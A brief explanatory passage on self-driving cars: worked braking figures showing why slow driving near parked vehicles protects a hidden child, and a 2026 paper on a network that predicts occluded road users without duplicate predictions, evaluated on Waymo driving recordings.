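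A car moving slowly enough can avoid a hidden child without having predicted that this particular child was there. Suppose a child steps out five metres ahead of a car that starts braking after 0.3 seconds and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. If the car was going 17 mph, it travels 2.3 metres before it starts to brake and reaches the child at about 10 mph. If it was going 10 mph, it stops after 2.8 metres in total.

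A car that slowed this much beside every parked vehicle would make little progress, so researchers also try to estimate where hidden road users are likely to be. Networks that do this often predict the same hidden person or vehicle several times, which makes planning harder and requires more computation. *Don't double it* (Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that must match each real road user with exactly one prediction during training. The network reasoned about hidden areas better than earlier methods did on recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.
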